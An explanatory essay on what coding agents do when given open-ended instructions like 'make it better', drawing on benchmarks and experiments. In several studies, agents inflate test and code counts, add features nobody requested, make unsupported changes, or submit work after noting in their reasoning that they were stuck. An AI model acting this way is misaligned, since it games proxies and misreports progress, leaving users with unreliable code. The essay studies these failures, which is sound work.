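# Delegating open-ended work to coding agents: what happens when the instruction is "make it good"

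## What coding agents are and what makes a task open-ended

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read, edit and run code over many steps, without a person typing each one. The model itself only produces text, and the tools turn some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, changing it or starting a program. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two well-known coding agents. Programmers first gave these systems small, definite jobs, like fixing one failing test. They now also give them open-ended goals like "improve this codebase" (all the source code behind a product), which don't specify what counts as an improvement. How an agent runs partly determines whether this works and how anyone would know.

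### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts the request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back. Now that the prompt includes the file's contents, the model can write a plan, request an edit, run the result, observe what happened and try again. In each of these steps, the model produces text, the harness acts on it, and the outcome goes into the next prompt.

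The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool request, typically a statement that the work is finished. The basic loop does not check whether that statement is true. In Bolin's example, the user looks at the diagram and replies that it lacks the bike shed, which starts a new turn. The closing message can also be a question, so an agent can ask what the person meant, but the loop does not require it to.

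Every call to the model includes the conversation so far, along with the tool outputs. A single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, so the text eventually reaches the limit of the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, input and output combined, that one call can hold. When the text passes a threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a much shorter version, then continues from there. In early versions, the user had to trigger compaction manually, and the replacement was a written summary. Codex now compacts the history automatically and keeps part of it in an encoded form that only the model can use.

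*Scroll* (2026), an article on Codex's memory limits, points out that the agent permanently loses any detail the compaction summary leaves out. The article describes an alternative from Lin and colleagues at Alibaba and Columbia University, who keep the history outside the prompt, where the agent can query it, and who gained 37.4 percentage points on the hardest benchmarks of long tasks. The loss probably hurts more when the goal is vague, because a remark at the start of the session that customers hate pop-up windows may exist only in the conversation, while a failing test still fails after compaction.

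The harness also adds a lot of text that the user never typed. Before the user's request, Codex inserts general instructions for the model, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and any standing instructions it finds in the user's files. A ten-word request therefore reaches the model after pages of text written by other people, so two products built on the same model can treat "make it good" quite differently.

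Edits to the agent's working copy don't immediately become part of the product. In most teams, the agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes. It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that run the software and check that it behaves as expected. Then the agent or a developer opens a pull request, which is a request to review the changes and add them to the main codebase. A server runs the tests again, a reviewer reads the changes and comments, and someone merges them or sends them back. Traditionally, a second person sees what changed during this review.

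Recent evidence weakens that point somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 pull requests that developers merged into Codex's own public repository between April 2025 and June 2026, and had three language models estimate how long each would take an experienced engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only 101 contributor-days, and Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less. Even so, someone has to review the additional code or merge it unread.

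### Three ways of working

The simplest way to use an agent is to make a request, let the agent work for a few minutes, look at the result, and ask again. The user's replies settle many decisions that the first request left open, as with the bike shed.

In a long autonomous run, the person states a goal once and comes back hours later to a finished message or a pull request. In the meantime, the agent works unsupervised, editing and testing many times, and it may compact its context several times.

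The third way is to repeat the same prompt in a loop. Programmers call this the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, after the dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*, and credit Geoffrey Huntley with popularising it. A short script restarts the agent with an empty context window each time it finishes. In the version that *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (2026) describes, the agent picks one unfinished item from a task list each round, implements it, runs the tests, saves the change if they pass, marks the item as done and writes down anything worth remembering. Files carry information from one round to the next: the history of changes, a progress log, the task list and a notebook of project conventions. The script ends when the list is empty or after a set number of rounds. In the article's simplest example, the script looks for a completion phrase in the agent's output, so the run ends when the agent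 declares the work finished.

Starting afresh keeps the context window from overflowing, but it only works with small items that clearly pass or fail. The article recommends replacing "Build the entire dashboard" with entries such as a navigation bar that highlights the current page in blue. A person who writes those entries is deciding what the dashboard will be. In Compound Product, a system described in the same article, one agent reads daily reports and picks what to build, another turns that choice into a task list, and a third writes the code. A model therefore makes the most important decision, what to build, before the pass-or-fail items are written.

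Two terms for programming with AI differ in how much responsibility the person keeps. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post for programming in which a person accepts the model's code, barely reads it and judges it by whether the program seems to work. "Agentic engineering" spread later as a name for professional work with the same tools, and Karpathy took it up in early 2026. The *Agentic Engineering Guide* from Software Mansion, a software consultancy, distinguishes the two by the standard of work around the agent. In agentic engineering, a human stays responsible for the outcome, and changes arrive in a form that people can review. Under the guide, agents may repair failing tests unattended, within limits, but for an open-ended feature they should produce a draft and leave it for a human to judge.

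### What makes a task open-ended

A task is open-ended when its wording, together with what the setting makes clear to a competent reader, does not determine which results count as success. The more results this leaves undecided, the more open-ended the task. A task can have many acceptable results without being open-ended. For example, many different programs can sort a list of names alphabetically, and it is clear from the instruction that all of them succeed. But if the instruction is "Make this module better," one agent might return the module at half its length and another might return it at twice the length with thorough error handling, and the wording gives no way to tell whether either has succeeded.

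"Good code" can mean many things. In *Writing code is cheap now*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that good code works, has been confirmed to work, solves the right problem, fails gracefully, is simple, is protected by tests, has current documentation and is easy to change later. He also lists others, from accessibility to scalability. Some of these qualities conflict. Failing gracefully takes extra code, and preparing for future changes can add complexity for changes that never come. Willison writes of "the subset of good" that a given project needs, but an instruction to make the code good doesn't specify which qualities are in that subset.

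Three other kinds of difficult task are easy to confuse with this one.

An underspecified request omits facts or choices that the requester could supply if asked. For example, "Send the invoices in the usual format" doesn't name the format, but if the office has always used PDF, the requester can say so. But asking "better in what way?" about the module may not help much, because the requester may only discover a preference on seeing the alternatives.

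A large task takes a lot of work, but the instructions can still leave no doubt about what counts as success. An example is translating 200,000 lines of code from one programming language to another so that every existing test still passes.

Some tasks have an exact goal but are still hard to check. One example is "Remove every way in which two parts of this program can block each other forever." Such a fault may appear only once in a million runs, so ordinary tests can miss it.

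An open-ended task can also be small and quick to judge, such as finding a better name for a confusing function. A request like "Rebuild our billing system so that it serves us well for ten years" has all four properties. "Serves us well" does not settle what counts as success, and the requester knows which countries the company is about to enter but has not mentioned them. The work would occupy a team for months, and no one could fully judge the result for ten years.

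### How capable the agents are

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that skilled people have also attempted and fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

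The length of task that leading models could complete, their time horizon, doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add tasks that would take people far longer, and conclude that capabilities are still rising quickly but becoming harder to measure. The growth rate looks more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%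 in every variant of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the spread between people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The choice of tasks is the more important limit for "make it good". The tasks in METR's established suite are self-contained and well specified by design, and a program can score them. The horizon on that suite therefore measures how large a task agents can manage when the task is not open-ended. METR has also found that performance drops substantially when the work is scored as a whole instead of on what a program can test.

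The November update also adds more open-ended tasks, which call for judgment, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to grade, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Yet recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 earned "borderline above the bar" on that same kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two verdicts are hard to reconcile, and at most they support real improvement from a low start.

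Workplace evidence suggests that models do worse on real work than on benchmarks, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at 80% reliability and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurement on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's figure. Those estimates are derived from a general capability index rather than METR's direct measurements of the models, so the exact multiples deserve little trust. The direction of the gap is better supported, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's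 original suite.

### The argument for worry

The case against handing open-ended work to an agent and trusting what comes back has four premises:

- The request leaves many outcomes open.
- The agent settles them by habit or by what it can measure.
- Its report and the usual tests do not show how it settled them.
- Finding out costs the person much of the labour that delegation saved.

If all of this is true, a person may have to redo much of the job to find out whether the work is what they wanted, even when it runs, passes its tests and comes with a confident summary.

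Each premise can be challenged. The existing code, its conventions and earlier conversations usually rule out many readings that the words of a request alone would allow. An agent's default choices may match what most people would have chosen, and where they don't, the agent can ask. Better reports and stronger checks could make its choices visible. Finding out what it chose may also take little effort, or hardly be worth the trouble. Willison recommends giving an agent work one would otherwise have skipped, because the worst outcome is finding ten minutes later that it wasted tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. This advice is sound for a throwaway experiment but much weaker for code that other people will build on. The argument needs all four premises to be true of the same task, so it can hold for the billing system but not for the function name.

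## What agents do when told only to make code better

The bluntest way to give an open-ended instruction is to tell a model to improve some code, then tell it again regardless of what it returns. Two programmers tried this and published their results. Their experiments bear on the second premise of the argument for worry, that an agent decides how to meet an open-ended request by habit or by what it can measure. Each experiment followed only one program, so neither proves much alone, but researchers have since run similar tests on many programs and models.

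### Four rounds of "write better code"

In January 2025 the data scientist Max Woolf gave a small programming problem to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model now several generations old. The program had to take a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, find those whose digits add up to 30, and report the difference between the largest and smallest of them. The first version was correct and ran in 657 milliseconds. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times. The model had no tools, so he ran each version himself and repaired the ones that crashed.

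The first revision calculated every possible digit sum in advance, which made the program 2.7 times as fast as the original. The second split the work into parallel pieces and was 5.1 times as fast as the original. The third added more structure but no better method, and the speed fell to 4.1 times the original. The fourth used a library that compiles Python into fast machine code, and ran about 100 times as fast as the original. It also added what the model called "enterprise-level features", such as performance monitoring and a formatted table of results, which Woolf had not requested.

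Woolf then started again, this time defining "fully optimized" code in the instructions as code with efficient algorithms, parallel processing where appropriate and no more code than the problem needed. The first answer was short and ran 59 times as fast as the original. The next revision was only 9.1 times as fast as the original, and it was wrong. It added up digits with a shortcut that works for hexadecimal (base 16) numbers but not for decimal ones. For example, 39 is written as 27 in hexadecimal, so the shortcut gives 9 (2 + 7) instead of 12 (3 + 9). The error remained through two more revisions, which ran 65 and 100 times as fast as the original, until Woolf pointed it out. The corrected program ran 95 times as fast.

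Defining "better" in the prompt brought most of the speedup in one answer and kept the monitoring out. It did not make the program correct, because a program that adds digits wrongly can still be very fast. Comparing a few digit sums with those of the slow original would have exposed the error at once. The vague prompt ended at about the same speed, which is better than its reputation suggests. The program got slower in the third round, but the largest gain came later, so anyone who had stopped there would have missed it.

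### Two hundred rounds of improving quality

Gricha (2025), in *The highest quality codebase*, ran a coding agent 200 times on one codebase, each time with the same prompt to improve the code's quality.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of TypeScript | 20,160 | 84,185 | 4.2 times |
| Tests | about 700 | 5,369 | 7.7 times |
| Comment lines | 1,541 | 18,749 | 12.2 times |

Some retellings have the codebase growing from 47,000 to 120,000 lines, but those totals also count JSON data files and Markdown documents.

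Tests probably make up much of the new code. The agent added 64,025 lines of TypeScript and about 4,670 tests, or 13.7 new lines for every new test. The new tests would account for roughly 73% of the added lines if they averaged ten lines each, and 36% if they averaged five. So the product's own code probably grew a lot too, though by less than 64,025 lines.

Meanwhile the agent neglected the end-to-end tests, which use the whole application as a user would and are the most likely to catch something broken by 200 rounds of changes. A codebase can therefore gain thousands of tests while its owner becomes less sure that the product works.

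One programmer who replied to Gricha on Hacker News, a discussion site, recognised the pattern. In this person's experience, Claude often finds the cause of a specific error message faster than a human would, but when asked what could be improved, it offers little beyond what an automatic style checker would suggest. It once warmly recommended a library that the programmer's team had already considered and rejected. When told the team's reason, it explained the library's flaw well. The model had the knowledge to reject the library, but the open question had not prompted it to use that knowledge.

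### Why the code kept growing

The number of tests is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, and with this proxy more always counts as better. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a short proof that helps to explain why this matters. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, that the code starts at quality V, and that each round of revision adds some gain g. All the gains together cannot exceed the room that is left:

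g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ 1 − V

If quality cannot exceed 1, code that starts at 0.6 can have at most four rounds that add 0.1 each, and over a long enough run the gains must shrink towards zero. The proof depends on that maximum, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that a truly open-ended objective would not have one. The number of tests has no maximum. Gricha's agent added an average of about 23 tests and 320 lines of TypeScript per round, and by test count round 200 was as worthwhile as round 2.

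The agent also treated the code as a new problem on each pass. An agent told to improve a codebase will find something to change, and it has no reason to suspect that the code was already changed in 150 earlier passes. Finally, in the prompt, Gricha told the agent not to ask questions and never allowed it to answer that no change was needed. It could comply only by editing, and adding a test or a comment is one of the safest edits.

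A better proxy for quality would help only to a limited extent. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of AI-written code and re-tested many of the techniques. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one their technique targeted. In the re-tests, telling a model to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems found by a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Feeding the analyser's warnings back to the model lowered the count, but a separate judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. With the warnings as the target, the code improved mainly in ways the analyser could count, an effect separate from any deliberate cheating.

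Kadam tested a simpler method, in which the model wrote several versions and the best one was kept, based partly on the analyser's findings. On most measures not used in the ranking, this matched or beat asking the model to revise its own work with the same number of model calls. Only one of 66 prominent techniques clearly beat the simpler method on that technique's own main target, which is about what chance would produce. Someone who wants better code but cannot say exactly what that means may get more from choosing between four attempts than from four rounds of "make it better".

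### Whether the prompt was built to fail

An obvious objection to the 200-round experiment is that its result reflects the prompt more than the agent, since an agent that must act 200 times and may not ask questions or decline will make 200 changes. A bounded instruction, such as removing duplicate code from one folder and then stopping, might have produced quite different results.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, ran an experiment that largely answers this question, because their agents were free to refuse. They took 50 short Java solutions to textbook problems and 10 larger, highly graded student projects, all of which they considered clean. A simulated developer asked an agent ten times in a row to refactor the code (improve its structure without changing what it does), but never said what to change or why. The agents ran on five models, including Claude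 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and each kept its memory of the conversation.

The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the short programs, Opus 4.8 first declined to edit at around the third request on average, while the GPT models mostly kept editing until about the tenth. By the time they first declined, the agents had added, deleted or altered 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained. On the student projects, they had changed fewer lines than the originals contained, so the high ratios are partly due to the short programs' length.

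Opus 4.8 was the quickest to decline on the short programs, but it resumed when asked again and changed more code after its first refusal than any other model. More reasoning effort didn't help. The agents changed even more before stopping when the simulated developer gave concrete, expert-style directions. These agents remembered their earlier work, so Gricha's fresh start on each pass cannot be the whole explanation.

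Most of the measured improvement came in the first turn. Complexity and analyser warnings fell sharply, then levelled off, while the number of links between parts of the code kept growing. The agents also split code up far more often than they merged it. On the student projects, GPT-5.5 moved code out into new functions or classes an average of 22.6 times per project and merged it back 0.1 times.

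Jiang and colleagues call this over-compliance, by analogy with chatbots that agree with whatever a user says. The term implies that an agent should refuse a tenth request. But a user who asks ten times presumably wants something, and it isn't absurd for an agent to assume so. The sharp first-turn gains also suggest that the code was less finished than the researchers assumed when they designed the study. Still, asking for a concrete goal was a better response, and the agents did so in 61% of the turns where they changed nothing.

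Experienced programmers also disagree about quality. One may value a thorough test suite that another considers a maintenance burden, so an agent that makes choices its owner dislikes has not necessarily made bad ones. That is a fair point about matters of taste, and it makes echoed complaints about "slop" less informative than they sound. But it doesn't explain why an agent would reverse its own choices. From each of the short programs, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 functions or other code elements that it had added in an earlier turn.

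### Loops that worked

Other people report good results from running agents repeatedly on a codebase. CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026) describes KubeStellar Console, an open-source project where about 81% of pull requests were accepted over 82 days and a bug report typically led to a merged fix in about half an hour. The author credits better measurement in the codebase, not a better model. The first step was to record every recurring correction in a file the agent reads. Some of the other evidence, such as 32 nightly test suites and 91% test coverage (the share of code that the tests run), is the same kind of number that rose in Gricha's experiment. The half-hour fixes are more persuasive because someone outside the loop had reported the bugs.

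*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a loop that ran for 127 rounds over nine days. Its agents looked for, ranked and fixed problems. More than 200 pull requests were merged, and the quality checks reached 100% and stayed there. From round 88 onwards, every remaining problem needed changes in a codebase that the loop could not reach. An automatic breaker then tripped in more than ten consecutive rounds, and two of the three reviewers recommended stopping. This loop had a list of problems that could run out and a way to report that it had, both of which Gricha's loop lacked.

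The best controlled results come from tasks with a score. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 for 15 rounds on each of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square. The agent could measure its progress in every round, and the researchers scored the final programs on examples it had never seen. On a programming contest problem, the best group of runs scored higher than the winning human entry.

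Liang and colleagues also varied a short statement of values in the agent's instructions. One version favoured openness, with an instruction to prefer bold changes to safe tweaks, while another favoured conservation. On the contest problem, all ten runs with the openness statement beat all ten with the conservation statement. Across the six tasks, the advantage was smaller but clear, and filler text of similar length made no overall difference. An agent can use a score to compare results, but not to decide in advance whether to rewrite an algorithm or merely tune it, and a few lines of general advice can influence that choice.

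Their data also show that higher scores went with larger and more complex programs, so the extra code may have been useful on these tasks. But nobody scored how easily a person could maintain the winning programs. The experiment therefore shows that long loops can work when the score measures what the owner wants, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the score doesn't.

### Improving code to win

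*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) tested a goal that falls between a precise score and "make it better". Models competed in pairs, each told to write a program that beats the other's at a game such as poker or simulated tank combat. Each tournament had 15 rounds. In every round, the agents edited their code, the programs played each other, and the agents received the game logs. Each agent had to decide for itself what to improve, and it remembered nothing from earlier rounds except what it had saved in its codebase. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments across six games.

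The goal was measurable, but most models made poor use of the measurements. Except for the two Claude models, each model made unsupported changes in more than 65% of rounds, meaning that neither the logs nor its own tests could justify them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall winner, tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one round in five.

The codebases also filled up with clutter. The number of files grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, and Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 per tournament, 18 of which it never used after the round in which it created them. This clutter did little to hurt a model's results, at least within 15 rounds. Yang and colleagues found no link between how many files or lines a model edited and how often it won. OpenAI's o3 created fewer than five files and came third, close behind two much messier models.

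They also found that models recover badly from losses. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Part of that gap would appear even if the model adapted perfectly, because a loss is evidence of a strong opponent, and the model faces the same opponent in the next round. The comparison with people is clearer evidence of weakness, since Sonnet 4.5 did not win a single round against an expert's program.

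### Decay when agents build on their own code

Clutter matters more when someone has to extend the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 36 problems divided into 196 steps. In each problem, an agent builds a small program and then extends its own code to meet new requirements, over three to eight steps. The requirements specify what the program must do and leave its internal structure entirely to the agent. The agent has less freedom than it would if told to "make it better", but the benchmark isolates internal structure, the part of quality that requirements usually leave out.

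The researchers tracked two proxies. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions, where each function counts according to this formula:

weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

A function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 160. Ten functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each also have a combined weight of 160. Functions with more than 10 paths count as overcomplicated, so a program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

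Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Opus 4.7 extended a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by writing nearly identical branches for seven options instead of one shared helper. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion rose in only 53% of them, and the agents' code was about twice as eroded as the human projects' code. The comparison is only suggestive, because each step in the benchmark adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while a typical change to an established project may be tiny.

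Instructions about quality gave the code a better starting point, but in most cases its quality still declined from step to step. A prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average of 0.34. But the share of steps at which GPT-5.5's program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The improvement in quality seems to conflict with Kadam's finding that quality prompts increase analyser warnings. The most likely explanation is that a list of specific habits gives a model more guidance than a general request for quality, and that the list overlaps with what the verbosity measure counts.

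Repeated revision can also make code less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten code samples that experts had checked for vulnerabilities and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times under four kinds of prompt. The average number of vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three. The prompt "Please improve this code to make it better" led to 67 vulnerabilities in total, compared with 38 for prompts about security, 124 for prompts about efficiency and 158 for prompts that requested new features. A precise goal can thus do more damage than a vague one if it conflicts with something the prompt leaves out.

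Ordinary mistakes also accumulate when the instructions are specific. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), models applied a series of follow-up requests of the kind developers prefer, and the average share of correct programs fell from 82% to 54% on one set of problems and from 75% to 44% on another. The losses depended heavily on the model, ranging from 19% for GPT-5 Nano to 69% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

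### Which results newer models have overtaken

The oldest findings describe models that few people would now choose for this work. Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, later used them for a series of much more ambitious projects, ending with an attempt to rebuild scikit-learn, a large Python library for machine learning, in Rust (summarised in Willison, 2026). He wrote long, detailed instructions for these projects, so they show how much the models have improved but not how they would now respond to "write better code". The vulnerability counts for GPT-4o are also dated, as are the CodeClash results in which models lost to human experts, which involved only models from 2025.

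Newer models have improved on some SlopCodeBench measures more than others. On Snorkel AI's current *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 16.3% of steps, barely more than GPT-5.5's 14.8%. Its verbosity has dropped to 0.158, below the human average of 0.19, so the claim that agents write wordier code than people no longer holds for every model. Its erosion is 0.559, still well above the human 0.34. Part of the drop in verbosity could come from the prompt, because Snorkel AI does not label which prompt each run used, and one of the GPT-5.4 entries matches the run that had the list of habits to avoid. At a lower effort setting, GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much, but its verbosity was 0.229 and its erosion 0.701.

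The refusal experiment is more recent, but the newest models it tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It is still unknown whether their successors stop sooner when the code is good enough. The SlopCodeBench leaderboard doesn't measure this, because every step of the benchmark gives the agent something new to build.

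## Missing requirements: when agents ask and when they guess

In the refactoring experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the simulated developer never said what to change or why, so an agent had little to gain by asking for a goal. Real requesters usually know much more than they type. If an agent can learn this by asking, the first premise of the argument for worry, that the request leaves many outcomes open, becomes much weaker. How much weaker depends on what the request leaves out and whether the agent notices.

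### Missing facts and unformed preferences

A hotel that orders a booking system knows whether it refunds same-day cancellations and which invoice format it usually uses, even if it leaves both out of its request. These are missing facts, and an agent can get each one by asking a question. The hotel may also have unformed preferences. For example, its staff may not know whether they want the calendar to open on the week or the month until they have tried both.

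When a person hasn't formed a preference, asking about it gets either "you decide" or an answer made up on the spot. The made-up answer is worse, because the agent then treats a whim as a requirement. Showing the hotel two rough versions of the calendar would help more than asking. The wording of a request rarely shows whether the person has a preference they left out or hasn't formed one yet. For example, "make the dashboard clearer" could come from someone with three specific complaints or from someone who just finds it confusing.

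### How guesses add up

Suppose that a request leaves five choices unstated, and that an agent guesses each one correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. This is an illustration, not a finding, since nobody measured the 0.6. It does show why an agent whose individual guesses are decent can still deliver the wrong product. On the same assumptions, asking about two of the five choices raises the chance to about 22%, and asking about four raises it to 60%. An agent that asked nothing would have to guess each choice correctly 87% of the time to have an even chance of getting all five.

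Assuming independence probably underestimates the agent's chances, because an agent that correctly guesses one of a company's conventions is more likely to guess the related ones.

### How much asking recovers

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps coding agents on realistic commissions. They built 100 tasks from software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Every task starts with an incomplete request and a folder of project files. The coding agent plays the freelancer. It can read the files and question a simulated client, another language model that has the complete requirements. A supervisor model checks the client's replies before the coding agent sees them. The coding agent decides when to stop asking, and then has to build the software with no further help.

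Automated acceptance tests then check whether the delivered software meets the stated requirements, and a task counts as passed only if every test passes. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers written questions about what the client wants, 512 of them across the 100 tasks. The answers help the researchers distinguish an agent that misunderstood the client from one that understood but wrote faulty code.

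GPT-6 Astra led the nine models with 67% of tasks passed, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. The order of the top models is uncertain because the test had only 100 tasks, which gives Astra a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 76%. GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39%.

Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models without any questions, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

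| Tasks passed | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 51.5% |

The last column is the gain from asking divided by the gain from having complete requirements. For Luna, asking gained 49 − 6 = 43 percentage points and complete requirements gained 75 − 6 = 69, so the ratio is 43/69, or 62.3%. For Flash, it is 34/66.

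Asking questions closed only part of the gap, mainly because the agents stopped too soon. When they chose to start building, they had obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the missing requirements in a typical conversation, depending on the model. They could work out some of the others from the files. Misunderstanding was a much smaller problem, as the agents misdescribed only 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Some failures had nothing to do with missing information, since Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even when it had the complete requirements.

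These results also allow a check on the illustration. Without asking questions, Luna met 37.5% of individual requirements but completed only 6% of tasks. After asking, it met 82.7% of requirements and completed 49% of tasks. The tasks have about five requirements each, so if successes were independent, Luna would have completed about 0.7% and 39% of tasks. The actual completion rates are higher because successes cluster, as expected, but they are still far below the rates for individual requirements.

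Guessing is probably less harmful than the 6% suggests. The tests call the software through fixed entry points, with particular inputs and outputs, and the agent could often learn these only from the client. A program that did the right job under a different command name would fail the tests, though a human client might rename the command or never notice.

The study's instructions told the agents to ask questions, including how the client would run the software and what its inputs and outputs should be. The experiment therefore shows how well agents ask when told to, but not whether they would ask unprompted. That limit matters more when the goal is as open-ended as "make it good".

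The researchers also excluded design-oriented tasks that are hard to evaluate objectively, and where a real client had changed a requirement, they kept only the final version. Every gap in the benchmark is therefore a missing fact that can be found in the simulated client's notes. In the original conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Some of the later ones may be preferences that clients formed when they saw early work, but we cannot tell from the data which were preferences and which were facts that clients had forgotten to mention.

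### Whether agents ask without being told

An older study, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o to shorten 500 detailed bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects into vague ones, and gave the full text to a simulated user who could answer questions. None of the six models tested asked the user anything unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to ask, every model solved more of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full reports. Only Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.5 were reasonably good at judging for themselves whether a report was too vague, with 89% and 84% accuracy.

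Asking helps only if the agent uses the answer. When the simulated user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, the model often searched the code for them anyway, and it solved slightly fewer of these tasks than of those where the user didn't name the files.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied gaps that emerge during the work. They planted three to five "blockers" in each of 300 tasks. These were missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that no agent could reasonably guess. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent can use a tool to question a simulated person, who answers only questions that address a blocker. With all the information up front, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide for itself what to ask,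 it solved 39%. On software engineering tasks, the figure fell from 69% to 9%.

OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing, and they built confidently on a wrong assumption. Opus 4.6 noticed more often but did not always act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers attributed to poor alignment with the task, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

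Newer models have closed much of this gap. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65, while GPT-5.4 scores 10. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be percentages of tasks solved, since GPT-5.4's 10 fits its result on that measure in the April paper and not its much higher score for question quality. The researchers chose tasks that leading models could solve about 85% of the time with full information, so a score of 80 leaves little room for improvement. Part of the rise may come from a change in the setup, because Opus 4.6 also rose, from a combined 24% in April to 38. Every agent in the benchmark also has standing instructions saying that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask that person about anything it cannot resolve, which an agent in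 ordinary use may not have.

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and told six models to either ask one question at a time or write the code. A typical ambiguity is "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or, less plausibly, A² + B. Models that wrote better code were not reliably better at asking, so general ability does not seem to be enough. Extra reasoning improved the code but barely helped the models find what was missing. Their questions also got much worse as the number of missing details rose, which is a bad sign for open-ended requests because they tend to leave out many details.

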